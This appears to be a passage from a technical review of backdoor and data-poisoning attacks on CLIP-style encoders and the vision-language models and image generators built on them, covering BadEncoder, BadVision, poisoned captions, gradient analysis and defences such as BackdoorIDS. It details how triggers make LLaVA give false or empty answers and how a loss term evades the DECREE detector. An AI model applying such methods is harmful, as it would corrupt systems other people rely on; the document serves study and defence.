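More surprisingly, a variant that trained only the image encoder also reached 0.991 on the main measure, even though the trigger was in the text. The unmodified text encoder already gives "xbtd" plus a car description a slightly different embedding from the car description alone, and the image encoder can learn to place aeroplane images near the triggered embedding. In reranking, this variant raised the target's first-place rate by only 21.5 points, compared with 96.5 when only the text encoder was trained. A trigger in the text does not prove that the backdoor is in the text encoder. Similarly, either encoder could produce most of the effect in Yang and colleagues' poisoned searches for sheep.

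*Rickrolling the Artist* described a backdoor confined to CLIP's text encoder in 2022, before Xiang and colleagues presented BadTextTower as filling a gap. The 2022 team put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool for LAION-5B and ran the same query 32 times, changing only one trigger character each time. The tool returned images close to the attacker's chosen descriptions. The 2022 paper shows examples but gives no success rate, so BadTextTower mainly contributes measurements, made on a collection about a million times smaller than LAION-5B.

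## From a backdoored image encoder to a vision-language model

A vision-language model usually relies on an image encoder that someone else trained, so a backdoor in that encoder can lead to a false description instead of a false label. But in every experiment that has demonstrated this, the attacker trained the encoder rather than only adding image-text pairs to its training data.

### How a picture reaches the language model

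LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often use to study backdoors, has three parts. As *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes, CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 576 vectors. A small two-layer network called a projector then converts them into the form that the language model, Vicuna, uses for words. Vicuna processes them together with the user's question.

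Write $f$ for the encoder, $h$ for the projector and $g$ for the language model, so that the answer to question $q$ about picture $x$ is $g(h(f(x)), q)$. Suppose an attacker replaces $f$ with an altered encoder $f'$ that gives any picture with the trigger $b$ nearly the same output as a target picture $x^*$. Then

$$
f'(x \oplus b) \approx f'(x^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h(f'(x \oplus b)), q) \approx g(h(f'(x^*)), q).
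$$

The model answers every question as though the user had shown it the target picture. Training the projector and the language model on clean data does not correct this, because it teaches them to describe the target picture well.

The argument assumes that the developer leaves the encoder frozen, as many do. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), comparisons of frozen and trained encoders have given mixed results, though in its own test, training the encoder greatly improved performance. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) covers designs that have no separate pretrained encoder, so they have no encoder backdoor to inherit.

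The language model also receives different vectors from the embedding used in classification and search. Many CLIP-style encoders produce one summary vector for the whole image and others for small regions. The contrastive loss compares the summary vector with the caption, but the models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* discard the summary vector and pass only the 256 region vectors to the language model. A backdoor that shifts the summary vector may not shift the region vectors as much.

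### BadEncoder: one encoder, many classifiers

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the idea that one bad encoder can compromise many systems. The attacker is either a dishonest provider or someone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. In both cases, the attacker never touches the classifiers that other people build on the encoder.

The attack trains the encoder to give pictures containing the trigger almost the same features as a reference picture of the target class, such as a truck. Other terms in the loss keep the features of the reference picture and of ordinary pictures close to their original values. A classifier that labels the reference picture as a truck will then probably label any picture containing the trigger as a truck.

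In one test, Jia and colleagues put three backdoors into a single encoder, each triggered by a square of a different colour. They then trained separate classifiers for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects on clean data. The attacks succeeded 93.35%, 100% and 100% of the time, respectively, and no classifier lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The team also attacked OpenAI's CLIP, one task at a time, and succeeded more than 99% of the time with both trained classifiers and zero-shot classification.

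The attacker's control depends on how the later classifier labels the reference picture. With three different truck photographs as the reference, the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier misclassified the second and third trucks. Using all three photographs at once restored the rate to 99.24%. A classifier with no truck class would give triggered pictures some other label, which the attacker might not be able to predict.

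### BadVision: control over a description

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) extended this idea to vision-language models with an attack called BadVision. Controlling a model's description of an image is harder than controlling a classifier's label. To change a label, an attacker only has to shift the image's features across the boundary between two classes, but a language model takes detailed features as input, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers.

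BadVision begins by fitting a trigger to the clean encoder, much as BadCLIP does. The trigger is faint noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and the same noise works on every picture. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder on 5,000 unlabelled images to minimise

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\operatorname{mean}\left[\cos(f'(x \oplus b), f(x^*)) + \cos(f'(x), f(x)) + \cos(f'(x \oplus d), f(x \oplus d))\right].
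$$

The first term moves the features of triggered pictures towards the target, and the second preserves the features of ordinary pictures. The third trains the altered encoder to process a different noise pattern, $d$, as the original encoder would.

That third term is meant to defeat DECREE, a detector that searches for a small pattern that gives unrelated images similar embeddings. DECREE treats a score below 0.1 as suspicious. The clean CLIP encoder scored 0.223, and the backdoored one scored 0.051 without the third term and 0.220 with it. But when the trigger had not been fitted to the encoder, adding the term lowered the score from 0.181 to 0.072, so its effect is less predictable than the main result suggests.

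When LLaVA-1.5 used the backdoored encoder, its captions mentioned the main subject of the target picture for 100% of triggered images from all five datasets. In the published examples, LLaVA described images of a boat at sea and a parked aeroplane as a painting in a museum, possibly the Mona Lisa. Similar noise succeeded only 25% of the time on average with the unmodified encoder, so most of the effect came from altering the encoder. The backdoored encoder also worked in the larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further backdoor training, as expected, since both versions use the same features.

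Liu and Zhang also tried BadEncoder on LLaVA's encoder, where it succeeded only about 2% of the time and ruined the model's ordinary captions. Jia and colleagues had altered CLIP without much loss of accuracy, so the ruined captions suggest that Liu and Zhang's version was badly tuned. On EVA, the encoder used by another vision-language model, MiniGPT-4, BadEncoder succeeded at least 99% of the time, about as often as BadVision.

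When the attack had high success in captions, other scores did not always fall much. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about images, was 26.8% with its original encoder and 25.6% with BadVision's trigger. The drop was small because its accuracy was already so low. LLaVA's accuracy on the same test fell from 78.5% to 35.1%, and many of its remaining correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, on which it did little better than guessing.

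### Blinding the model

A second version of BadVision, which has no target picture, trains the encoder to move the features of triggered pictures away from their normal values and apart from one another. The table shows LLaVA's results on 2,000 items per test. The first three rows give CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The last two rows give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

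| Test | Original encoder | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 83.4 | 0.4 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 62.4 | 0.3 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.5 |

A developer who tested this model on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong. The higher caption scores without the trigger probably reflect small changes in wording, since the model did not get noticeably better at answering questions.

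With the trigger, LLaVA scored lower than it would have by guessing, because it had mostly stopped giving usable answers. In the targeted experiments, more than a third of the questions in GQA and VQAv2 had yes-or-no answers, so random guesses should get about one in six of all questions right. LLaVA replied to one question with "The word or phrase" and to another with a string of repeated letters. A person would notice this at once, but an automated system acting on the output might not. The targeted attack is harder to notice because its false descriptions are fluent and stay consistent over several questions.

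Both versions assume that the trigger reaches the encoder intact. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that image processing could destroy such faint noise as pictures spread online. They leave open how to make an invisible trigger that survives this processing.

### Whether poisoned web data could do the same

No published study appears to have trained a CLIP-style model on poisoned image-text pairs from the web, built a vision-language model on its encoder, and evaluated that model's output. This gap matters because poisoning web data is how an outsider with no access to training could affect such a system.

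Liu and Zhang tested part of this route by applying Carlini and Terzis's attack and BadCLIP to two smaller CLIP encoders and measuring how similar triggered pictures became to a chosen target picture. On COCO, Carlini and Terzis's attack raised the average similarity from 0.232 to 0.265 for one encoder and from 0.120 to 0.126 for the other. BadCLIP raised it to 0.244 and 0.127, respectively. BadVision reached 0.850 on LLaVA's encoder. Liu and Zhang conclude that poisoning cannot control features precisely enough, because captions omit much of a picture's detail and the attacker cannot predict exactly which features training will produce.

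This is good evidence that poisoned captions cannot make a model describe one particular picture in detail. But an attacker might only want the model to call a dog a banana, which does not require the dog's features to match those of any single banana photograph. Liu and Zhang did not connect these poisoned encoders to a language model, so the test does not show what a language model would have written.

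Other evidence is mixed. Xiang and colleagues found that a strong backdoor from poisoned pairs carried over to classifiers trained on the image encoder's features, but they did not test a vision-language model. Carlini and colleagues made harmless pictures trip a safety filter by poisoning LAION-400M, which shows that bad web data can affect a component built on CLIP. But that filter uses the summary embedding that the contrastive loss trains, while LLaVA uses the region vectors. If a patch backdoor works mainly by making the summary depend on the patch, the vectors for other regions may still represent the dog correctly. A vision-language model might then mention both a dog and a banana, or ignore the patch.

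### When the developer trains or checks the encoder

A developer who does not freeze the encoder might remove the backdoor by accident. Liu and Zhang tested this by training their backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean Flickr images for three passes. The targeted attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. This backdoor is much more durable than the poisoned link between sheep and aeroplanes, which disappeared after 50 steps of clean training. But the test used a small amount of training, and a developer who trains the encoder together with a language model would use a different loss and usually far more data, so the test does not show whether BadVision would survive that.

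Developers can also check each picture as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a picture with more and more blank squares and tracks its embedding. An ordinary picture's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered picture's embedding stays almost still until the squares cover enough of the trigger, then jumps. The method needs neither clean reference data nor the encoder's training set, and the researchers report that it works on the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. As described, it divides the picture into 256 squares, covers one more at each step, and uses the first three-quarters of the steps, so each picture requires about 190 passes through the encoder, which could be too slow for a busy service.

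### Using a backdoored CLIP to clean other data

Some developers use CLIP's predictions without building its encoder into their own model. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to find poisoned images in an ordinary classifier's training set. Their method flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability, or if the classifier learns that label unusually easily. They then used CLIP's predictions to guide further training, to make the classifier forget what it learned from the flagged images while keeping what it learned from the clean ones.

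They also tested three cases in which CLIP itself had a backdoor. In the first, CLIP's trigger differed from the one in the dataset. In the other two, the triggers were the same, but the target classes matched in only one. After cleaning, CLIP's trigger worked on the classifier at most 0.6% of the time, and the dataset's trigger at most 0.1%. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 92.3% to 92.8%.

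A backdoor in CLIP with a different trigger should do little harm, because it stays inactive if no image in the dataset carries that trigger. Using the same trigger and target is a harder test, because CLIP's predictions then match the false labels and don't reveal the poisoned images. The second check catches those images, because the classifier learns a simple patch very quickly. CLIP's predictions also had little weight in the further training.

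Xu and colleagues tried only one simple patch in these cases, and a trigger that the classifier learned more slowly might escape the second check. The result also offers little reassurance to anyone who filters web data by CLIP's similarity score alone, as LAION did. A backdoored CLIP could give a high score to a triggered picture with a false caption, and no second model would check the pair.

### The text encoder in image generators

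Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reuse the other half of CLIP, the text encoder, whose output guides the generator. *Rickrolling the Artist* replaced only the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using one trained to encode any prompt containing a trigger as if it were a prompt chosen by the attacker.

One trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter. Swapping a single letter usually replaced the requested scene with something unrelated, though some prompts needed more than one swap. Other backdoors changed only one aspect of the picture, such as by making it black and white. Planting a backdoor took less than two minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers note that developers usually reuse such encoders as they are, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training.

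As in text search, the trigger must also get into other people's prompts, and the researchers suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert it. Before building on a text encoder, a developer could check it with Wang and colleagues' detector. Across 3,600 attacked and unattacked models, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.9%, and each scan took about five minutes.

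Newer image generators may be harder to control through a backdoor in one component. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the earlier attacks mainly targeted versions of Stable Diffusion with a single text encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 uses several. If only one has a backdoor, the others still encode the user's prompt.

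## Why so few pairs are enough

Someone who only adds pairs to a web dataset must rely on the ordinary contrastive loss. As the attacks with matched captions showed, that loss has the strongest effect on pairs the model does not yet match, so a false caption influences the model more than a true one.

### How strongly one pair pulls

Take one image in a batch. Let $s$ be its cosine similarity to its own caption, $s_j$ its similarity to another caption $j$, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The image-to-text part of the loss for this image is

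$$
-\log p = -\frac{s}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).
$$

Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives $-1/\tau$ from the first term and $p/\tau$ from the second, which add up to the gradient already used for matched captions. Training therefore pulls the image and its caption together with strength $(1-p)/\tau$. By the same calculation, training pushes the image away from each other caption with strength $p_j/\tau$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that caption. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the total strength of the pushes equals that of the pull. The text-to-image half of the loss works the same way.

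Suppose a batch has 1,024 pairs, the size that Carlini and Terzis used, and the temperature has fallen to 0.01. A clean pair that the model has learned might have a similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.10 between its image and each of the other captions. A poisoned pair that the model has not learned might have a similarity of 0.10, the same as a random caption. These similarities are assumptions, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

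| Pair | Temperature | Own caption | Other captions | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, learned | 0.01 | 0.30 | All 0.10 | 0.000002 |
| Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.10 | All 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Clean, with one close rival | 0.01 | 0.30 | One 0.29, the rest 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Clean, same similarities | 0.07 | 0.30 | All 0.10 | 0.983 |
| Poisoned | 0.07 | 0.10 | All 0.10 | 0.999 |

In the idealised batch at a temperature of 0.01, the poisoned pair's loss gradient is about 470,000 times as large as a clean pair's, and about 460 times as large as those of the other 1,023 pairs combined. The poisoned pair's similarity has to rise by only 0.07 for the model to give the false caption a probability of one half.

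### What the idealised batch leaves out

The last two rows of the table use CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07. At that temperature, even a clean pair with a similarity of 0.30 pulls almost as hard as the poisoned one. The poisoned pair's advantage develops only as the model learns the clean pairs and the temperature falls.

Real batches also contain captions that nearly fit the wrong image. If a second caption about a dog has a similarity of 0.29 to a dog photograph, the clean pair's $1-p$ jumps from 0.000002 to 0.27, and the poisoned pair pulls less than four times as hard. This weakens the argument less than the numbers suggest, because of the direction of the pull. Write $u$ for the image's embedding, $v$ for that of its own caption and $v_j$ for the others. If $u$ can move freely, training moves it in the direction

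$$
\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j} p_j\,(v - v_j).
$$

When the only other caption that closely matches a dog photograph is also about a dog, what the two captions have in common cancels out. The image's embedding then moves towards the details of its own caption rather than towards dogs in general. If an attacker instead pairs the photograph with a false caption about a banana, and the batch also contains a true dog caption, the true caption gets nearly all of the weight $p_j$. The embedding then moves from "dog" towards "banana", as the attacker intends.

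Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a rare gradient 470,000 times as large moves the model's weights much less than 470,000 times as far.

A strong pull on the model cannot fully explain why so few poisoned pairs are enough, because web data already contains many wrong captions that pull just as hard. Google's raters found about 10% of CC3M's captions unsatisfactory, which would be roughly 330,000 pairs, or about 100 in every batch of 1,024. When a backdoor used 300 pairs, the data contained over a thousand bad captions for every poisoned one.

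Unlike randomly wrong captions, the poisoned captions agree with one another. If $K$ wrong captions point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, their combined pull along any one direction is typically about $\sqrt{K/d}$. For 330,000 captions and the 1,024 dimensions of Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50, that is about 18. By contrast, 300 captions about bananas have a combined pull of nearly 300 in the direction they share. Even 18 overstates the interference with the backdoor, since none of the badly captioned pictures carries the patch. The three pairs of a targeted attack have a combined pull of only about 3, but the noise again comes from other pictures and affects the target only through what they have in common with it.

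Ordinary errors can agree by accident, as they seem to have done for the 798 birthday cake images in CC3M, but they usually don't. When Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs their detector scored as most unusual, zero-shot accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point.

### Memorising odd pairs

A model might learn false pairs simply because it memorises anything that doesn't fit. *Captured by Captions* measures this by training two models on the same data, except that only one of them sees the pair in question. For an image $I$ and caption $T$, it calculates how well they fit together in each model compared with random test data:

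$$
A = \cos(I,T) - \operatorname{mean}_t \cos(I,t) - \operatorname{mean}_i \cos(i,T).
$$

Here $t$ denotes unrelated captions and $i$ denotes unrelated images. The memorisation score is $A$ in the model trained on the pair minus $A$ in the model trained without it, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers took about 70,000 COCO pairs, shuffled the captions of 500 of them, and trained on the full set for 100 passes. The mis-captioned pairs had an average score of 0.586, against 0.440 for clean pairs. Fitting the false pairs barely affected the clean pairs' scores, which averaged 0.438 in a model trained without any shuffled captions.

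Models can memorise pairs without repetition. In a model trained once on each of seven million YFCC pairs, the average score was 0.425, and the most strongly memorised pairs again had captions that barely described the picture, including an email signature from a phone. This matters because a model may train on a large web dataset for only a few passes.

Memorisation could be nearly all an attacker needs for a targeted attack, because the user later presents the same photograph that was in the training data. But it cannot explain a backdoor, which has to work on photographs the model has never seen. The experiment shows that a model can fit isolated false pairs, but because the shuffled captions had no common subject, it doesn't show that a group of such pairs can teach the model a rule.

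The text encoder memorises more than the image encoder, which is less helpful to an attacker who needs the image encoder to change. This gap is uncertain because the paper reports the scores inconsistently. It gives average scores of 0.209 for text and 0.168 for images on a measure designed for single encoders, but elsewhere gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score.

Like CLIP, ordinary classifiers memorise mislabelled examples more than others. *Captured by Captions* analyses individual neurons and places CLIP's memorisation between that of classifiers and image-only models. Memorisation helps explain why poisoning works, but it doesn't explain why CLIP would need less poison than a classifier.

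### Where the poisoned images end up

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) propose that contrastive learning mixes the embeddings of poisoned images with those of the target class. They compared ordinary classifiers with three image-only contrastive methods, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. These methods train an encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two random crops.

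The researchers put triggers on pictures from the target class, using 1% of the training data. They then measured what share of the nearest neighbours of clean pictures in that class were poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean pictures from the class. In the classifiers, poisoned and clean pictures with the same label formed separate groups.

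During training, the classifiers' loss on poisoned pictures often fell to almost zero within a few passes, well ahead of the loss on clean ones, whereas in contrastive learning the two fell at a similar pace. A trigger that was too strong could also fail. With SimCLR, a patch 5 pixels wide succeeded 57.0% of the time, but one 10 pixels wide succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if the encoder can still recognise the target class in a poisoned picture, because nothing else connects the trigger to the class.

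That last condition doesn't apply to most attacks on CLIP, where the caption makes the connection. Li and colleagues leave image-text models to future work, and the evidence from CLIP mostly points the other way. Huang and colleagues found that patched images clustered tightly, far from clean data. Their detector gave a patched image a higher outlier score than a clean one in 99.86% of comparisons.

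The detector compares each image with a random sample of about 2,000 pairs, which would contain very few bananas, so a patched image lying among banana photographs might still look isolated. This makes it only an indirect test of overlap with the target class. But in the BadCLIP experiments the plain patch failed under a linear probe, which is also evidence against overlap with real photographs.

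Matched-caption poison is closer to what Li and colleagues studied, since it also puts the trigger on pictures of the target class. Huang and colleagues' detector was slightly less accurate on this poison, at 97.1% with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, its accuracy was only 71.5%. That might be a sign of overlap, but the attack succeeded only 19% of the time in that model, so the transformer may not have learned the trigger.

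Overlap and tight clustering can occur together. In Li and colleagues' own SimCLR model, triggered pictures lay much closer to one another than pictures of any clean class. Overlap may help a backdoor last, which is why BadCLIP creates it deliberately, but CLIP can apparently learn a backdoor from a few pairs without it.

### What a caption adds

The contrastive loss by itself doesn't seem to make poisoning easier. The table shows Li and colleagues' success rates when 1% of the data was poisoned with the same kind of trigger, a change to certain spatial frequencies in the picture. All the poisoned pictures came from the target class, and the classifier's labels for them were correct.

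| Dataset | Classifier | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 61.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 98.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 48.1% |

On ImageNet-100, which has the largest and most varied pictures, the classifier was by far the easier target. Someone attacking an image-only method cannot caption a picture of a dog "banana", so the only way to link a trigger to a class is to show them together and rely on the random crops.

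*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes CorruptEncoder, an attack that works indirectly by putting an object of the target class and the trigger in the same picture. The encoder learns the false link only when one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger. The researchers calculated how to make that more likely and reached a success rate of 89.9% on one set of 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 14.3%, 20.5% and 53.2% for three earlier attacks. They used 650 poisoned pictures, or 0.5% of the data.

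They also tested attacks on CLIP, with 500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 from Conceptual Captions (0.1%). In favourable cases, Carlini and Terzis's method did slightly better than CorruptEncoder had done without captions. The two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned examples, but the CLIP models trained for 30 passes instead of 200, so poisoned examples came up about 15,000 times during training instead of 130,000. The patch was also much smaller, 16 pixels wide instead of 40. The networks and datasets differed too, so not all of this advantage is due to the captions.

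The caption attack failed completely in unfavourable cases. The table lists success rates for five target classes, measured with a classifier trained on the image embeddings.

| Target class | Carlini and Terzis's attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 96% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor (a dog breed) | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet (a parrot) | 0.1% | 89% |

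Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of clean pairs that show the class and name it. The false captions bring patched images close to the word "komondor". If the training data contains almost no captioned komondors, the word isn't close to photographs of the breed, so a classifier trained on photographs won't label the patched images as komondors. Their own attack uses half its pairs to link the word to the breed, each showing a real example of the class with a correct caption.

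This could also explain why Carlini and Terzis found backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but not under a linear probe, since zero-shot classification needs only the link from patch to word. The explanation is untested because Zhang and colleagues don't report zero-shot results for the five classes, but it does suggest that some published success rates depend on a convenient target. Huang and colleagues, for example, chose "banana" partly because it appears often in CC3M.

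The attacker can thus use the caption to state the false link in every poisoned pair, and the clean data teaches the model what the word means. This explanation has the best experimental support of those considered here.

### Captions without a fixed list of labels

A classifier compares every picture with every label on its list, so each clean dog picture trains it to lower the score of "banana", whatever else is in the batch. CLIP compares a dog picture only with the captions in the same batch. In Yao and colleagues' count, most ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions in a million pairs. Even for a class with 30, a dog picture in a batch of 1,024 would be compared with one of those captions only about 3% of the time.

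The resistance this removes may be weak anyway, which would make the attacker's advantage small. A trained classifier already gives "banana" a probability near zero for a clean dog picture. The push away from a label is proportional to that probability, so further clean pictures add little resistance.

The results for the five target classes don't establish whether a lack of competing captions is the main reason CLIP is vulnerable. Rarely mentioned classes were the hardest targets, whereas this explanation predicts they would be the easiest. But the test used a classifier on image embeddings, which would miss an attack that brought images close only to the text. A fair test would train a CLIP-style model and a classifier on the same pictures, with captions that contained only the class names.

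### Whether clean data holds the poison back

RoCLIP is based on the argument that clean pairs reinforce one another's gradients but not those of poisoned pairs, which suggests that clean data should hinder the poisoning. Yang and colleagues also report that, early in training, similarity rises more slowly within poisoned pairs than within clean ones.

The gradient formula suggests that they are right about the early stage, but that the balance can change later. Suppose there are 3,000 clean dog pairs and three poisoned pairs that share one dog photograph, with the same assumed similarities as before. At a temperature of 0.07, the clean pairs' combined pull is about 980 times as strong as that of the poisoned pairs. At 0.01, once the model has learned the clean pairs, the poisoned pairs pull about 470 times as hard as all 3,000 clean pairs together. Once the model also fits the poisoned pairs,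 their pull fades too, and little pull remains from either set to undo what the model has learned.

Evidence about the early stage of training is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained a model on data that included 15 pairs matching a picture of a deer with captions about trucks, then found the closest caption to each picture from a random pool. Clean pictures mostly matched captions from their own category, while the deer did not match captions about trucks. However, the model was trained with RoCLIP, which is designed to prevent the false link, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, the same researchers reported that poisoned and clean pairs were already indistinguishable after one pass through the data.

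Huang and colleagues provide an indirect check on whether models learn poisoned pairs slowly, because one detector they tested flags pairs with a low average loss over the first ten passes through the training data. With a ResNet-50, pairs carrying the patch had a higher loss than clean pairs in about 72% of comparisons, as one would expect if the model learned them slowly. For the targeted attack and all the other single triggers, poisoned pairs had the lower loss in 55% to 64% of comparisons, so slow learning is not a general feature of poisoned pairs.

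Clean data may have more effect after the attack than during it. In their BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues argue that a low poison rate dilutes the poisoned gradients and makes a backdoor fade faster in later training. They also note that little theoretical work has examined why some backdoors last and others don't.

### The claimed advantage over ordinary classifiers

Carlini and Terzis compare their poison rate of 0.01% with an average of 1% for earlier backdoor attacks, and they state that the 1% is for clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct. Their own attack used false captions, which a clean-label attacker can't do, so the 100-fold difference doesn't establish that CLIP is 100 times easier to poison. Yang and colleagues also state that the 1% is for clean-label attacks, but Huang and colleagues leave this out and say that supervised attacks generally need 1% to 10%.

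The two works that Carlini and Terzis cite for the 1% figure are also an imperfect fit, because neither covers a standard backdoor attack on a classifier. One describes targeted attacks rather than backdoors, according to its title. The other is about backdoors in self-supervised learning, and Zhang and colleagues use it as one of their image-only baselines.

Much of the difference between CLIP and classifiers disappears when the attacks on both use correct text. Huang and colleagues' matched-caption attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded 95% of the time at a poison rate of 0.07%, about one-fourteenth of 1%. False captions reached 100% at 0.01%, so using them lowered the poison rate needed within CLIP by roughly a factor of seven. The factors of fourteen and seven are only rough because the search behind those rates was coarse. The matched-caption attack mostly failed at 0.07% against a vision transformer,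 so the gap between CLIP and classifiers may be smaller for that architecture.

Part of the remaining difference may come from dataset size. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, a common dataset for classifier experiments, means poisoning 500 of its 50,000 training images, which is close to the 300 images used in the CC3M backdoor.

The most important question is how a classifier responds to false labels at very low rates, and there are reasons to expect it to be vulnerable. The usual classifier loss has the same gradient as CLIP's, apart from the temperature, so a mislabelled picture also produces a much larger gradient than a correctly labelled one that the model has learned. A classifier also has no text encoder that could absorb part of the effect.

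None of these papers measures how much less poison CLIP needs than a classifier when the attacker can write false text. The closest result is a false-label attack on classifiers by Li and colleagues, which succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on three datasets with 1% of the data poisoned. That shows 1% is enough, but a smaller share might also work. The difference could be anything from the full factor of 100 down to nothing until someone trains a classifier on a few million labelled pictures with a few hundred false labels among them.

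## Whether more data or larger models weaken the attack

Most published counts of poisoned pairs come from datasets of a few million pairs, while companies train on hundreds of millions or billions. A larger dataset offers no protection if an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs. If the attacker instead needs a fixed share of the data, a backdoor that takes 300 pairs in CC3M would take about 760,000 in Clipstral's pool of 7.6 billion.

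One formula covers both possibilities. Let $M^*$ be the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs to reach a given success rate, and $N$ the number of clean pairs:

$$
M^* \propto N^{\alpha}
$$

An exponent $\alpha$ of 0 means the attack needs a constant count of poisoned examples, and an exponent of 1 means it needs a constant poisoning rate. The exponent can also fall in between. At 0.5, 100 times as much data would require ten times as many poisoned examples.

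### Backdoors in 50,000 to three million pairs

Carlini and Terzis varied the amount of clean data by training on subsets of CC3M, from 50,000 pairs up to three million. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor z-score stayed almost constant over the whole range, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the score was just as high up to a million pairs but dropped at two and three million. They suggest that once the model has trained on the poison more than some threshold number of times, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

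A threshold in the poison rate would also explain these results. The 75 images still worked in a million pairs, a rate of 0.0075%. At that rate, 300 images would keep working up to four million pairs, which is more than CC3M contains. The flat line for 300 images is therefore consistent with the attack needing either a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed rate. The drop for 75 images is more informative, because if the attack strictly needed a fixed number, they would have worked equally well at every dataset size.

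The z-score also limits what the experiment can show. The strongest backdoors were already close to its maximum, so the score could hide some weakening, and it does not measure whether the model gives images the attacker's label. A model trained on 50,000 pairs would recognise very few objects, and Carlini and Terzis report no attack success rates for the smaller datasets.

### Single images in three datasets

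Targeted attacks on single images have been tested on much larger datasets. The last column gives an upper bound on the share of training steps that included poison for a given image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Poisoned pairs per image | Poison rate | Success | Steps with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% (32 models) | 0.1% |
| YFCC subset | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% (apparently 32 models) | 0.1% |
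| LAION-400M | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% (10 images, one model) | 0.75% |

From the first row to the last, the dataset grew 136-fold and the poison count grew 333-fold. This does not support the idea that the poison count stays constant as the dataset grows.

The comparison between CC3M and YFCC is better evidence because the same researchers used the same method on both. Carlini and Terzis's statement that YFCC was not much harder to poison holds only for the poisoning rate. The attack used 15 poisoned pairs on YFCC and three on CC3M, but succeeded half as often on YFCC (20% against 40%). If only the count mattered, it should have succeeded more often there. Taken at face value, the two results imply an exponent of at least 1. With 32 models each, the difference in success could be chance, so an exponent of exactly 1 would also fit.

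YFCC's captions are also noisier than CC3M's, which Yao and colleagues thought made false associations harder to learn. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from the text rather than the number of pairs.

The LAION-400M result is weaker evidence about the exponent than the dataset's size suggests, because Carlini and colleagues report only one poison count, 1,000 pairs per image. At CC3M's rate, about 400 pairs would have been enough for a 40% success rate, but they report no test with 400 pairs or fewer. The result shows that 1,000 pairs can be enough in a dataset of that size, but not that an attacker needs that many.

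Several other differences make the comparison with CC3M unreliable. The attacker in the LAION-400M test could not write the captions, which probably raised the number of pairs needed. The researchers also chose classes with at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and common classes may be easier targets. They used a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50 and batches three times as large, though the number of passes was nearly the same (32 against 30). All ten attacks also shared one model.

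### Keeping the poison rate fixed

Another way to test the two views is to increase the number of poisoned examples in proportion to the dataset. The success rate should then stay the same if the attack needs a constant fraction of poisoned data, but rise until the attack works nearly every time if it needs only a constant number of poisoned examples.

Yang and colleagues ran this test on COCO, with the attack that makes searches for boats return dogs. They fine-tuned CLIP on the full dataset, half of it and a quarter of it, and poisoned 0.24% of the pairs each time (about 1,420, 710 and 355 pairs). The attack's strength did not correlate with dataset size. The attack could have been stronger, since a dog appeared in the top ten for only about half of the queries on the full dataset, and a higher poison rate strengthened it in a separate test. The result supports the view that the attack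 needs a constant poison rate, rather than a constant number of false pairs, as the dataset grows.

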